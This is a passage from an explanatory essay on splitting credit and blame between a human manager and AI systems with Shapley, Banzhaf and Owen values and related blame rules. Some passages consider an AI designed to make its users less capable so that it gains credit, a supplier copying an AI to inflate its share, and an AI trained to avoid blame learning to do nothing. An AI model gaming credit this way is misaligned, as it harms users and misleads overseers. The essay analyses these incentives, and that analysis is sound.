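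More data about past jobs may not settle what would have happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues, who ran the sepsis simulation, note that several causal models can fit the same observations but predict different effects for a different action. To get one answer, they had to add assumptions about how chance events work. A firm can test some of its own assumptions more directly, for example by asking a structural engineer to examine the rejected plan without saying who rejected it.

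In earlier work on blame, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that no agent should receive more blame just because the person assigning it is unsure how the agents behave. They call this rule *Blackstone consistency*, after the jurist's saying that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Similarly, a firm that can only place the chance of disaster between 0.2% and 4% would use 0.2% when deciding how much to blame the AI's supplier. The AI's share is then positive, at 44.9, so the supplier receives no blame. But the Shapley shares must add up to 90, so giving the supplier the benefit of the doubt lowers the manager's credit to 45.1.

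When the firm decides whether to keep a manager checking the AI, caution instead favors the higher estimate. At 4%, running the AI unchecked would lose an average of 342 points per job, and it would be foolish to assume 0.2% merely because nobody has proved a higher figure. The firm can therefore reasonably use a low estimate to assign blame and a high one to decide on safety.

### Missed dangers and wrong vetoes

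The assumption that the manager always catches the dangerous plan is also doubtful. People searching for something rare often fail to see it, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

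The effect also occurs outside laboratories. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards, and describes it as hard to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain a target. A manager who has read forty harmless lists in a row is in a similar position, though these rates may not carry over because reading a warehouse plan is different from searching an image.

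Suppose our manager misses 30% of the dangerous plans and lets them through. Disasters then happen in 0.6% of all cases, and the expected joint value falls from 90 to

0.994 × 90 + 0.006 × (−10,000) = 29.5

The manager alone would save 40, so the firm would now be better off without the AI. The Shapley value still gives the manager 105.3 points because an unchecked AI would be much worse. The AI stops being worthwhile once the manager misses about a quarter of the dangerous plans, but the manager's credit does not show this.

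A manager can avoid every disaster by rejecting every list and using their own plan. The joint value is then 40, and the manager's share is ½ × 40 + ½(40 + 141.2) = 110.6. A manager who never uses the AI gets more than four fifths as much credit as one who judges every list perfectly. When credit is calculated after the fact, a wrong veto on an ordinary day loses the firm 50 points but lowers the manager's share by only 25, from 35 to 10.

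Fewer misses may also mean more wrong vetoes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried for improving the detection of rare targets, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of searches with many targets and telling participants how they had done, but it also led to more false alarms.

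The firm could try something similar by slipping fake dangerous plans into the manager's lists. Suppose this reduces misses from 30% to 10%, but the manager also starts rejecting one in ten safe lists and falling back on their own plan. Fewer disasters add 40.4 points per job and the wrong vetoes subtract 4.9, so the training is well worth it. If a disaster took away 1,000 points instead of 10,000, fewer disasters would add only 4.4 points per job, and the same training would leave the firm slightly worse off.

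## How does the person's share change when several AIs propose?

The firm could buy more AIs and have the manager choose among all their plans, instead of training the manager to spot dangerous ones. The manager would have the same veto, but the Shapley value could give the manager nearly all the credit or very little, depending on whether the AIs can replace one another.

Suppose that m AIs propose, that the finished work is worth 1, and that neither the manager nor the AIs can achieve anything without the other side. The players join in random order, so the manager is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places. If any one AI is enough, the manager makes the work possible from every place except the first, when there is no AI yet:

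person's share = m/(m + 1)

If the work requires every AI, perhaps because each plans a different part of the building and the parts have to fit together, the manager makes it possible only by joining last:

person's share = 1/(m + 1)

With one AI, the manager's Shapley share is ½ under both formulas. With nine, it is 0.9 if any one AI is enough and 0.1 if the work requires all of them. The manager's refusal would lose the entire value in either case, so the difference-made rule gives the manager a credit of 1 in both. The Shapley shares differ because they also depend on how necessary each AI is. When any one is enough, each AI gets only 1/90, since it adds value only if the manager joins first and it joins second. When all nine are required, each is as necessary as the manager and also gets 0.1.

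In intermediate cases, where the work requires any k of the m AIs, the manager's share is (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), so the manager gets half when the work requires five of nine AIs.

### One landlord and many peasants

Both formulas are special cases of a game from Shapley and Shubik (1967), in *Ownership and the Production Function*. As Shapley describes it, a landlord owns a cornfield but does not work, and m peasants own no land. If l of them work the field, the crop is worth f(l). The landlord is equally likely to join after any number of peasants from none to all m, so

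landlord's share = [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(m)]/(m + 1)

and the peasants split the rest equally. If one peasant can bring in the whole crop, the landlord gets m/(m + 1). If the harvest fails unless everyone works, the landlord gets 1/(m + 1). If every peasant adds the same amount, the landlord gets half, however many peasants there are.

A competitive market would pay each peasant only what the last one hired adds. When one peasant is enough to work the land, an extra one adds nothing, so the landlord takes the whole crop. The Shapley value still gives the m peasants 1/(m + 1) of the crop between them. Shapley gives a reason for this in a similar game, where some players own right gloves, others own left gloves, and only pairs are worth money. If there are slightly too many right gloves, their owners could agree that two of them will stay out of the market, which would make left gloves the plentiful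 ones. This threat gives the right-glove owners some bargaining power. Peasants can strike together, so the argument is a good reason to give them a share, but it is a weak reason to give credit to nine copies of a program.

### A second copy of the same AI

In the warehouse, the manager can also save 40 alone. Suppose the firm buys a second AI that produces exactly the same ten plans as the first. The savings stay at 90. The manager contributes 40 when joining first and 90 − v(AI) when joining second or third, so

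person's share = ⅓ × 40 + ⅔ × (90 − v(AI))

The table gives the manager's share for different numbers of identical AIs. The last column is for software that acts unless someone stops it, on the day the manager catches the dangerous plan.

| Identical AIs | AI can act without approval | AI needs approval | Disaster caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 65 | 5,065 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 73.3 | 6,740 |
| 9 | 31 | 85 | 9,085 |
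| No limit | approaches 30 | approaches 90 | approaches 10,090 |

With m copies, the manager comes after at least one AI with probability m/(m + 1). Copying the AI therefore has the same effect as giving more weight to the order in which the AI joins first. The bottom row matches the fixed-order rule's result with a single AI. A firm can undo the Shapley value's equal treatment of the two orders by installing the same software several times.

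None of these changes seems justified, because the second list contains nothing new. In the last column, the manager's share rises by 1,675 for catching the same dangerous plan. The AIs' combined share falls from −4,975 to −6,650, even though an extra copy doesn't make the plan more dangerous.

*Power and size* (Brams and Affuso, 1976) describes a related effect in voting, the paradox of new members, in which some existing members gain power when new ones join. It reports real cases after new states joined the US Electoral College and new countries joined the European Community's Council of Ministers. The manager's rise from 65 to 73.3 is less of a paradox if the second AI comes from a competing supplier, because the manager then depends less on either AI.

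Copying can also benefit whoever does it. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved that when each player adds less the more others are already present, a player who joins twice under different names never loses Shapley credit and may gain some. In their example, a player adds 3 alone, 2 on average when one other player is present, and 1 when both others are. Its share is 2 if it joins once, but the player and its copy together receive 2⅓.

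The AI that can act without approval fits this description, since it adds 60 points alone and 50 to the manager's own planning. Installing it twice raises its supplier's combined share from 55 to 56.7. The theorem doesn't cover the other two columns, where the AI adds more when the manager is present and the supplier loses by copying it. For example, when the AI needs approval, two copies together get 16.7 points, while a single copy gets 25.

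### How the Banzhaf index treats copies

With three or more parties, the Banzhaf index differs from the Shapley value because it gives the same weight to every group a player might join, as if a coin toss decided whether each of the other players was present. The Shapley value gives the same total weight to every group size.

The difference is large with nine AIs. When any one is enough, the manager's Banzhaf credit is 511/512, or 0.998, because nine coin tosses almost always include at least one AI. The manager's Shapley share is 0.9. When the work requires all nine, the Banzhaf credit is 1/512, or 0.002, because the tosses almost never include them all, while the Shapley share is 0.1. The ten players' Banzhaf credits then add up to only 0.02, so the index leaves 98% of the value unassigned.

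Using the Banzhaf value removes the reward for making one copy. Han and colleagues prove that a player and its copy together get the same Banzhaf credit as the player would alone. In the warehouse example, software that can act without approval gets 55 points in total, with or without one copy. A second copy would reduce the total to 41.25, so the supplier has no reason to add one.

But the manager's credit still changes when the second AI arrives, and the credits no longer add up to the savings. With software that can act alone, the manager gets 32.5 and the total is 87.5. With software that needs approval, the manager gets 77.5 and the total is 102.5.

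The Banzhaf index can also assign more blame than the whole shortfall, as it did when Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated four agents who all behaved badly when at least two needed to behave well. If the shortfall is 1, each agent's blame is 3/8, because each agent is decisive in three of the eight groups it could join, and the total is 1.5. The Banzhaf index is therefore a poor replacement for the Shapley value when the shares must add up to the whole.

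### Are ten samples ten players?

Many systems produce a list of options by running one model several times. If each run counts as a player, a firm can change the manager's share by changing the number of runs.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Answers from separate runs of the same model were almost uncorrelated once that model's average answer to the question was subtracted. But every run shares the model's average error, which more runs cannot remove. Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because their average errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme questions.

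*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much independent information a panel of nine AI judges provides. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

To set the manager's share, the firm needs to know how much worse the best available plan would be with fewer samples. Effective votes don't measure this. They measure how much a panel gains by combining its judgments, while the manager picks one plan and ignores the rest. Replacing nine with 2.18 in the formula m/(m + 1), which would lower the manager's share from 0.9 to 0.69, would therefore be a mistake.

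That depends on how different the samples are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models repeat both themselves and one another when answering open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this evidence, partly because the earlier paper uses answers to unrelated questions as the baseline for judging how similar answers to one question are. Yet in one of their own tests, which asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. They also found that different prompts reliably increased the variety of answers, so a firm that gets a repetitive list can try varying its prompts.

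Suppose the ten warehouse plans are ten samples, none has any effect without approval, and all but the top-ranked and fourth-ranked would save less than the manager's own 40. If each plan is a player, the eight weaker plans get nothing. The fourth-ranked plan gets 18.3 points, the top-ranked plan gets 3.3 as a possible substitute, and the manager gets 68.3, close to the 65 the manager gets when the whole AI is one player. If all ten plans were identical and each saved 90, the manager would get 85.5.

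Both ways of counting are legitimate, because the firm could remove one sample or the whole model. If it is deciding how many samples to pay for, each sample should be a player. Each model should count as one player when the firm divides credit between the AI and the manager, because dropping a model removes all of that model's samples at once.

### The Owen value

Sometimes we need to divide credit at both levels, for example between the manager and the AI and then among the AI's plans. The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a way to do this in 1977. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the *Owen value* as a two-step process. First, each group counts as a single player and receives a Shapley share. Then each group's members divide its share, taking into account what each member could achieve with the other groups.

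The Owen value counts only the joining orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. If the two identical AIs form a group, the manager must come before both or after both. The manager's share then returns to 35 when the AIs can act without approval, 65 when they need it, and 5,065 for the caught disaster. These shares stay the same however many copies join the group.

For the list of ten plans, the Owen value gives the manager 65, the fourth-ranked plan 20 and the top-ranked plan 5. The AI as a whole gets 25, the same as it would get as one player, and most of this goes to the plan the staff used.

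*Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) lists the conditions that Owen used. Owen kept efficiency, additivity and the null-player condition, but split symmetry into two conditions. Members of the same group who make the same difference get equal shares, and so do groups that make the same difference when each group acts as one player.

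However, grouping the AIs can hide how much the manager depends on each one. If all nine form one group, the manager's share is ½ whether any one of them is enough or the work requires them all. That is right for nine copies of one model, which the firm would gain or lose together, but not for nine competing suppliers, because a manager who can replace any of them is in a much stronger position than one who needs them all. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points to Owen's work for cases where groups already exist, but the firm still has to identify the groups.

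A supplier could exploit this by selling the same AI through two companies. If the firm treats them as separate groups, the supplier's total rises from 55 to 56.7 when the AI can act alone. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a "shell company attack" and study it in markets for training data. They propose giving each group the sum of its members' individual Shapley values. They prove that only this method meets versions of Shapley's conditions and keeps a group's value the same however the others are grouped.

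This works well if the individual units are fixed, as the data points in a dataset usually are. It does not help with copies, because two identical AIs would get 56.7 points in total whether they belonged to one company or two. A supplier can copy an AI at almost no cost, so the Owen value is the better remedy here, provided the firm can find out which AIs are copies of each other.

### Paying publishers for the same fact

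Duplicates cause a similar problem in news. When an AI answers a question using a fact that many publishers reported, someone has to decide which of them to pay. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) breaks articles into single facts and comments, compares three payment rules, and shows that each rule is the Shapley value of a different game.

| Payment rule | What a group of publishers is worth |
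|---|---|
| Equal sharing | The fraction of the answer's facts that the group can supply |
| First to publish | The fraction of the answer's facts that someone in the group published first |
| Completing the answer | 1 if the group can supply every fact, otherwise 0 |

An answer might contain two facts, one reported by a single newspaper and the other by nine. Equal sharing and the first-to-publish rule both give the single newspaper 0.5. Equal sharing splits the other 0.5 among the nine, while the first-to-publish rule gives it all to whichever of them published first. Under the third rule, a partial answer is worth nothing, so the single newspaper is in the same position as the manager with nine interchangeable AIs and gets 0.9.

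Shapley's conditions don't determine which of these games a marketplace should use, just as they don't determine the baseline. The first-to-publish game assumes that a later report is worthless even if the original disappears. Mobius and colleagues acknowledge that this is not literally true, but the game gives the same payments as crediting publishers in the order they published. If the warehouse counted only the first AI to produce a plan, the second would be a null player and the manager's share would return to 35, with no need for groups.

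The researchers tested the rules on answers to 1,974 search queries about the war between Iran and the US, all from one hour in June 2026. On average, 22.4 publishers had reported each fact or comment that the answers cited. Established news organisations received 41.9% of the money under equal sharing and between 46.3% and 49.6% under the first-to-publish rule, depending on how the researchers handled missing publication times. The third rule also gave them 49.6%, but it divided the money very differently among individual publishers, with 66.3% going to those that were the only source of some fact in an answer.

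The choice of players mattered here too. Randomising the order of articles instead of publishers benefited publishers with many stories about the same fact, and raised the established organisations' share from 41.9% to 45.3%. An AI supplier could get the same advantage if every sample counted as a player.

When the researchers looked only at the articles retrieved for each query, 86.2% of the cited facts and comments seemed to have a single source, and all the rules paid almost the same. Similarly, if a firm records only the AI whose plan it used, its records won't show whether another AI offered the same plan.

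## Do these rules reward good proposals and good choices?

A rule that describes past contributions well can still give people a reason to do worse work in future. A supplier that earns more by selling the same AI twice will probably do so, and other incentives appear once a share of credit decides what someone earns. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes Index, a scheme meant to pay publishers and independent creators their estimated Shapley value when AI agents use their work. Engineers already train AI agents on approximations to the Shapley value, and an employer could use it to judge staff.

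### Half of what a better choice is worth

The Shapley value splits every extra point equally, so a manager who picks the fourth-ranked plan instead of the top-ranked one saves the firm 30 more points but gains only 15. Suppose the firm pays managers their share, and a manager would want 20 points for the work of reading all ten plans carefully. The reading is worth doing, because the 30 points it saves exceed the 20 the manager would want for it. But the manager would end up 5 points worse off, and so has no reason to do it.

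The supplier is in the same position. If it had to give up 7 points to add a plan that saves 100, it would receive only 5 of the 10 extra points, so it would leave the list as it is.

To give both parties the full value of an improvement, the firm would have to pay out two points for every point it gained. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in 1982, showing that a rule that divides exactly what a team produces will generally fail to lead every member to put in the right amount of effort. The difference-made rule avoids the problem because its credits don't have to add up to what the team produces. Under this rule, the manager gets the full 30 for careful reading, but the firm can end up paying more than the two parties have saved.

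The fixed-order rule also gives the manager the full 30, and its shares do add up to the total. But it credits the AI only for its top-ranked plan, so the supplier would have no reason to put anything useful in the other nine places on the list.

The next table compares the rules when one thing changes by 10 points. Each cell gives the change in the manager's credit, then the change in the AI's.

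| What changes | Savings | Shapley value | Fixed-order rule | Permission rule | Difference-made rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager chooses better, or picks a better plan that the AI has added lower on the list | +10 | +5 / +5 | +10 / 0 | +5 / +5 | +10 / +10 |
| The AI's top-ranked plan improves, but the manager still picks the fourth | 0 | −5 / +5 | −10 / +10 | 0 / 0 | −10 / 0 |
| The manager becomes worse at planning alone | 0 | −5 / +5 | 0 / 0 | −5 / +5 | 0 / +10 |

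Engineers who train AI agents have more freedom than a firm with a payroll, because training rewards don't come out of a budget and needn't add up to a fixed total. In *Who Deserves the Reward?*, for example, a worker agent's reward combines the difference it made to the run, a reward the whole team shares for a correct answer, and a reward for valid use of tools. The proportion of worker agents that did harm fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, though that drop reflects all three rewards together.

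### Gaining from the other party's weakness

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes training teams of language models on Shapley shares, and argues that this discourages competition and rewards cooperation. That is right about the joint value, since every increase in it benefits both parties. But while the joint value stays at 90, one party can gain only at the other's expense. Suppose that the manager comes to rely on the AI, and that the manager's unaided plans now save 20 instead of 40:

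AI's share = ½ × 60 + ½(90 − 20) = 65

person's share = ½ × 20 + ½(90 − 60) = 25

The AI's share has risen from 55 to 65, although the firm saves exactly as much as before. The increase reasonably describes the manager's greater dependence on the AI, but if the rule is used to set payments, the supplier gets an extra ten thousand dollars a year for making its customers less capable. It could do this without any obviously harmful act, by designing the AI to hand over finished plans without explaining how to draw one up.

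Experiments suggest that people's unaided performance can fall quickly after they work with an AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants a series of fraction problems, and gave some of them an AI assistant that would supply the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set everyone the same three problems. Participants who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these, and the others solved 74%.

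That gap may be an overestimate, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and some weak participants could have passed this check with the AI's help. In a second experiment, where the researchers tested everyone's ability beforehand, the figures were 71% and 77%. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people with no AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain this difference in scores.

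These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the evidence from longer use at work is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel for precancerous growths. Working without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced an AI detector and in 22.4% afterwards, though other changes over those months could explain the fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with such a detector, and found no significant change in what they detected without it. A fall from 40 to 20 is therefore possible, but a firm shouldn't assume it. If the manager's planning declined by the same proportion as the Polish doctors' detection rate, the AI's share would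 rise to about 59.

The manager has a similar temptation. The manager's share rises by half a point for every point that the AI's result without the manager falls, which is also why credit for vetoes grows with the danger. Suppose the manager tells the supplier about the loading door that jams, and the AI then ranks the 90-point plan first. The warehouse still saves 90, and would now do so even without the manager, but the manager's share falls from 35 to 20. A manager whose pay depends on that share would earn more by keeping quiet about the door.

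Some of these incentives are good. The manager also gains half a point for each point of unaided skill, which is a reason to stay in practice and be ready to take over if the AI fails. The firm could measure both solo values at the start of a contract and leave them fixed, so that neither party could gain by weakening the other. But then the manager would have no financial reason to practise, and the shares would gradually go out of date.

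### When evaluators can see who relied on the AI

People also change their behaviour when others can see how much of the work was their own. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. A personnel specialist rated the workers, and these ratings guided which 30% would get a second job at double the pay. For some workers the specialist saw only their final accuracy, and for others the specialist also saw how often they had switched.

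Workers who knew that the specialist could see their switches adopted the AI's recommendation in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They adopted it less often even though Almog had told them that the specialist would look for whoever was likely to be most accurate when doing the same task with the AI's help. Reassuring the specialist that all the workers had good records made no difference.

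The workers may have been right to worry. When Almog asked returning workers to rate one another, the raters penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, even though only their partner's accuracy affected their pay.

Counting switches is cruder than calculating a Shapley share. If the solo values are fixed, the manager's Shapley share rises only when savings rise, so the manager gains nothing by rejecting a good plan just because it came from the AI. That can change if the coalition values depend on which plan the manager picks.

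### A worse plan can earn more credit

Doron-Arad and Mossel proved their theorem about fairness and incentives in November 2026. In their model, the *creator* can produce different versions of a work, and each version has its own coalition values, which record what each group contributed to it. Suppose our manager can use the AI's plan, which saves 100, or their own, which saves 10.

| The manager uses | v(person) | v(AI) | v(both) |
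|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's plan | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A self-made plan | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The theorem concerns three fairness conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the value of the version that the creator chose.
- *Nullity*: a party that adds nothing to any group in any version gets nothing. This is weaker than the usual null-player condition, because a party that contributes only to an unused version may still get credit.
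- *Submodularity*: overlapping contributions must not earn extra credit. Take any two games and form two new ones, one with the larger of the two values in every cell and one with the smaller. A party's credits in the new games must not add up to more than its credits in the original two.

Additivity implies submodularity, because the maximum and minimum of two numbers add up to the same total as the numbers themselves. The Shapley value therefore meets all three conditions.

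Doron-Arad and Mossel call a rule *incentive compatible* if the version that earns the creator the most credit is always one of the most valuable versions. They require this only when the creator adds something in at least one version. By the theorem, no incentive compatible rule can meet all three fairness conditions.

The manager's two plans show why. Suppose the manager uses the AI's plan. We can split the game into two parts, one with the bottom row of the table set to zero and the other with the top row set to zero. In the second part, the chosen plan is worth nothing, so by efficiency the credits add up to zero. Since the model doesn't allow negative credit, each party gets zero.

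Taking the larger value in every cell of the two parts gives the original game, and taking the smaller gives zeros everywhere. By submodularity, neither party can get more credit in the original game than in the part with only the top row. The credits add up to 100 in both, so neither party can get less. The self-made plan that the manager didn't use therefore has no effect on the credit.

The last step of the proof uses nullity, which gives 0 to anyone who adds nothing. With only the top row left, the manager adds nothing and gets 0, while the AI gets 100. If the manager uses the self-made plan, the same argument leaves only the bottom row, where the AI adds nothing and the manager gets all 10. A manager who wants credit will therefore choose the plan that saves 10, and the firm will lose 90 points. The self-made plan could save even less, so the firm could lose nearly all of the savings.

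The argument never uses symmetry, so it applies to the fixed-order rule as well. Giving the two joining orders different weights would not help.

But the theorem shows only that every such rule fails in some cases, and a firm can avoid this one by setting the coalition values differently. The table is based on what each party contributed to the plan the staff carried out. If the firm instead uses fixed solo values, and the AI needs approval, v(person) is 10 and v(AI) is 0 whichever plan the manager picks. The manager's Shapley share is then 55 for using the AI's plan and 10 for using the self-made one. A firm that pays managers by share should keep the solo values the same whichever plan the manager picks.

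If the AI can act without approval, its fixed solo value is 100, and the manager's share is 5 for choosing the AI's plan and −40 for choosing their own. The manager still has the right incentive, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that coalition values are never negative and never fall when another party joins. It therefore excludes a manager who makes the result worse, or an AI whose unchecked plan would lose 10,000 points.

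### Giving up submodularity

Doron-Arad and Mossel show that a rule can be incentive compatible and still meet efficiency and nullity if we drop submodularity and additivity. One such rule divides the total equally among all *influential* players, those who add something in at least one version. The manager and the AI both qualify, so the manager gets 50 for using the AI's plan and 5 for using the self-made one. Because the manager's share is the same fraction for every plan, the manager always gets the most credit by choosing the most valuable plan.

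The drawback is that the shares no longer measure contribution. The AI gets 5 points for the self-made plan, to which it added nothing, and a manager who could have saved only 10 alone gets half of the 100. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this to citations in science, which acknowledge earlier work without quantifying it.

Another rule they mention comes closer to measuring contribution. It divides the total in proportion to 1 plus the sum of each party's solo values across all the versions, which is 11 for the manager and 101 for the AI. The manager then gets 9.8 points for using the AI's plan and 1 for using the self-made one. This rewards the better choice, but the manager has little reason to choose carefully because they receive less than a tenth of each extra point.

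*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) proposes a different replacement for the Shapley value, partly to improve the incentives of creators whose work AI systems use. The *least core* minimizes the largest shortfall between any group's credit and what that group could achieve alone. In the warehouse it gives the same shares as the Shapley value, 35 for the manager and 55 for the AI. Each share is 5 less than that party could achieve alone, and any other split would increase one party's shortfall. In the example with two plans, the least core also gives the manager 0 for the AI's plan and 10 for the self-made one, so it doesn't solve the problem for two parties.

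### More blame for a better result

Triantafyllou and colleagues found a similar conflict in 2021, in rules for dividing blame. They argue that if the others behave as before, an agent should never get more blame for switching to behaviour that gives the team an equal or better result. They call this *performance monotonicity*. They proved that no rule can satisfy it together with efficiency, symmetry and *invariance*, which means that an agent gets no blame if changing its behaviour would not have helped any group.

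Their proof uses a small game with two agents, which fits the warehouse if we multiply its rewards by 50. In the first case, the AI drafts nothing and the manager does nothing, although either could have produced a plan that saves 100. The shortfall is 100, and since the two are in the same position, each gets 50 points of blame. Suppose instead that the AI starts a poor reorganisation that saves 45 and that the manager can't change once it is under way. The shortfall is now 55, and the AI gets all the blame for it because the manager couldn't have reduced it. The AI's blame has gone up from 50 to 55 even though it raised the savings from 0 to 45.

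This is a defensible account of what happened, because the AI is now the only party that could have done better. But using it as a training penalty is a mistake, since an AI trained to avoid blame would learn to do nothing.

### Blame for stepping in

The same conflict can discourage oversight. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a grid of 64 squares on which two agents control a single piece. One agent steers towards a goal, but sometimes treats squares with heavy penalties as if they were ordinary. The other agent can replace any move with a better one, but incurs a small penalty each time.

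The researchers trained the overriding agent on different assumptions about how often its partner goes wrong. The agent performs best when the assumption is correct, so a rule that rewards good performance should assign it the least blame in that case. The Shapley value did not, and neither did the Banzhaf index, which is identical to the Shapley value when there are two agents.

The two-party formula suggests a reason. Half of the overriding agent's blame depends on how far the team would still fall short if the other agent were perfect. A perfect partner needs no overrides, so in that comparison every override counts as waste, even one that was useful in practice.

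A warehouse example shows the effect. Suppose that errors in the AI's plans cost 10 points on average, which reduces savings from 90 to 80. The manager can catch all the errors by checking, but the checking costs 6 points, so savings are then 84. If the manager checks, neither party could improve the result by changing alone, and both together could save 6 more. If the manager doesn't check, the manager alone could have saved 4 more, and the AI alone could have saved 10 more by making no errors. The manager's Shapley blame in the two cases is

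with checking: ½ × 0 + ½(6 − 0) = 3

without checking: ½ × 4 + ½(10 − 10) = 2

A manager who wants to avoid blame will skip the checks, although they are worth 4 points to the firm.

### A rule that leaves some blame unassigned

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose an alternative called *average participation*. For each group of agents, it takes the improvement that the group could have made by behaving differently. It divides this equally among the group's *pivotal* members, meaning those whose change of behaviour would have helped at least one group. An agent's blame is the sum of these amounts divided by the number of possible groups. With two parties there are three groups, which are the manager, the AI and the pair. If the manager doesn't check, the blame is

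manager: ⅓(4 + ½ × 10) = 3

AI: ⅓(10 + ½ × 10) = 5

| | Savings | Shapley blame: manager / AI | Average participation: manager / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager checks | 84 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| The manager doesn't check | 80 | 2 / 8 | 3 / 5 |

The manager now gets less blame for checking. Average participation also gave the overriding agent on the grid the least blame when the agent's assumption about its partner was correct.

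The rule achieves this by giving up efficiency. It assigns only 2 points of the 6-point shortfall when the manager checks, and 8 of the 10 when the manager doesn't. It leaves more unassigned when agents could have improved the result only by changing together. If the manager and the AI could have saved another 90 points, but only by both changing, each gets 15 points of blame and the other 60 go unassigned. With four agents who all had to change, the rule assigns one fifteenth of the shortfall in total.

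Average participation also satisfies only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies when the same agents are pivotal before and after the change. When the poor reorganisation saves 45, the AI's blame falls from 50 to 36.7. But if it saved only 5, the AI's blame would rise to 63.3, even though saving 5 is better than saving nothing.

Assigning less blame can reduce penalties, which Triantafyllou and colleagues warn can encourage bad behaviour. Even a rule that never blamed anyone would meet all the basic conditions except efficiency. A firm that fines its supplier and its managers in proportion to their blame could try to compensate by raising the fines. With two parties, average participation assigns them between a third of the shortfall and all of it between them. Tripling the fines would ensure that they always covered the loss, but they would total three times the loss when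 either party alone could have prevented it.

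## What do the splits look like in measured human-AI work?

The savings in the warehouse example are invented, so they show how the rules divide credit but not what shares are realistic. Triantafyllou and colleagues calculated Shapley shares for a clinician and an AI in their simulation of sepsis treatment. Other experiments measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, so we can calculate the shares ourselves.

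### How one treatment affects later decisions

In each round of the simulation, the AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician accepts or overrides it. A course of treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital sooner. Triantafyllou and colleagues varied a trust parameter, which sets how likely the clinician is to accept the AI's choice. They generated 600 failed courses of treatment, tested all the alternative actions, and kept the 8,728 that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points.

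A different action changes the outcome in two ways. The patient's body responds differently, and the clinician and the AI then make different decisions. To isolate the decisions of one party, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, compare three versions of events. For the clinician, they are:

1. The alternative treatment replaces the original one, and everyone reacts to it.
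2. Everything happens as it did in the real run.
3. The patient gets the original treatment and the AI repeats its real recommendations, but the clinician makes the later decisions they would have made in version 1.

The clinician's *agent-specific effect* is the chance of success in version 3 minus the chance in version 2. The AI's effect is the same calculation with the roles swapped. For the joint effect, both parties act as in version 1.

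The separate effects of the clinician and the AI, and their joint effect, serve as the coalition values of a small game, with a value of zero when neither takes part. The sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95%, because how much each party's decisions matter depends on the other's decisions. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect.

The clinician's credit shrank as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything. In the warehouse, a manager who accepts everything still gets 20 points for being able to plan alone. The sepsis game gives no such credit because its coalition values measure changes in what the clinician does, and a clinician who never overrides the AI does the same thing in all three versions. The Shapley value can therefore be used to detect empty approval if the game is set up this way.

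But the zero applies only to the clinician's reactions to a change made elsewhere. It doesn't show that clinicians are blameless if they could have saved the patient by overriding the AI and never tried.

This way of setting up the game can also deny credit to parties that only give instructions. In another of the group's experiments, a language model told two delivery agents what to fetch and where to take it. When the researchers made one agent pick up a different object, the model changed its instructions and the agent took a new route. The agent got all the credit for the later decisions, because the model's new instructions have no effect while the agent's actions are held fixed. The AI in the sepsis simulation can get a share of the credit because its choice takes effect unless the clinician steps in.

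### One failed treatment

In one run, giving vasopressors at step 10 would have had an 82% chance of success. The researchers attribute 45.6% of the effect to later decisions and the rest to the patient's response. We can work out all three parts from their figures.

| How the other treatment would have helped | Percentage points | Part of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's response | 44.6 | 54.4% |
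| The AI's later decisions | 21.7 | 26.5% |
| The clinician's later decisions | 15.7 | 19.1% |
| Total | 82.0 | 100% |

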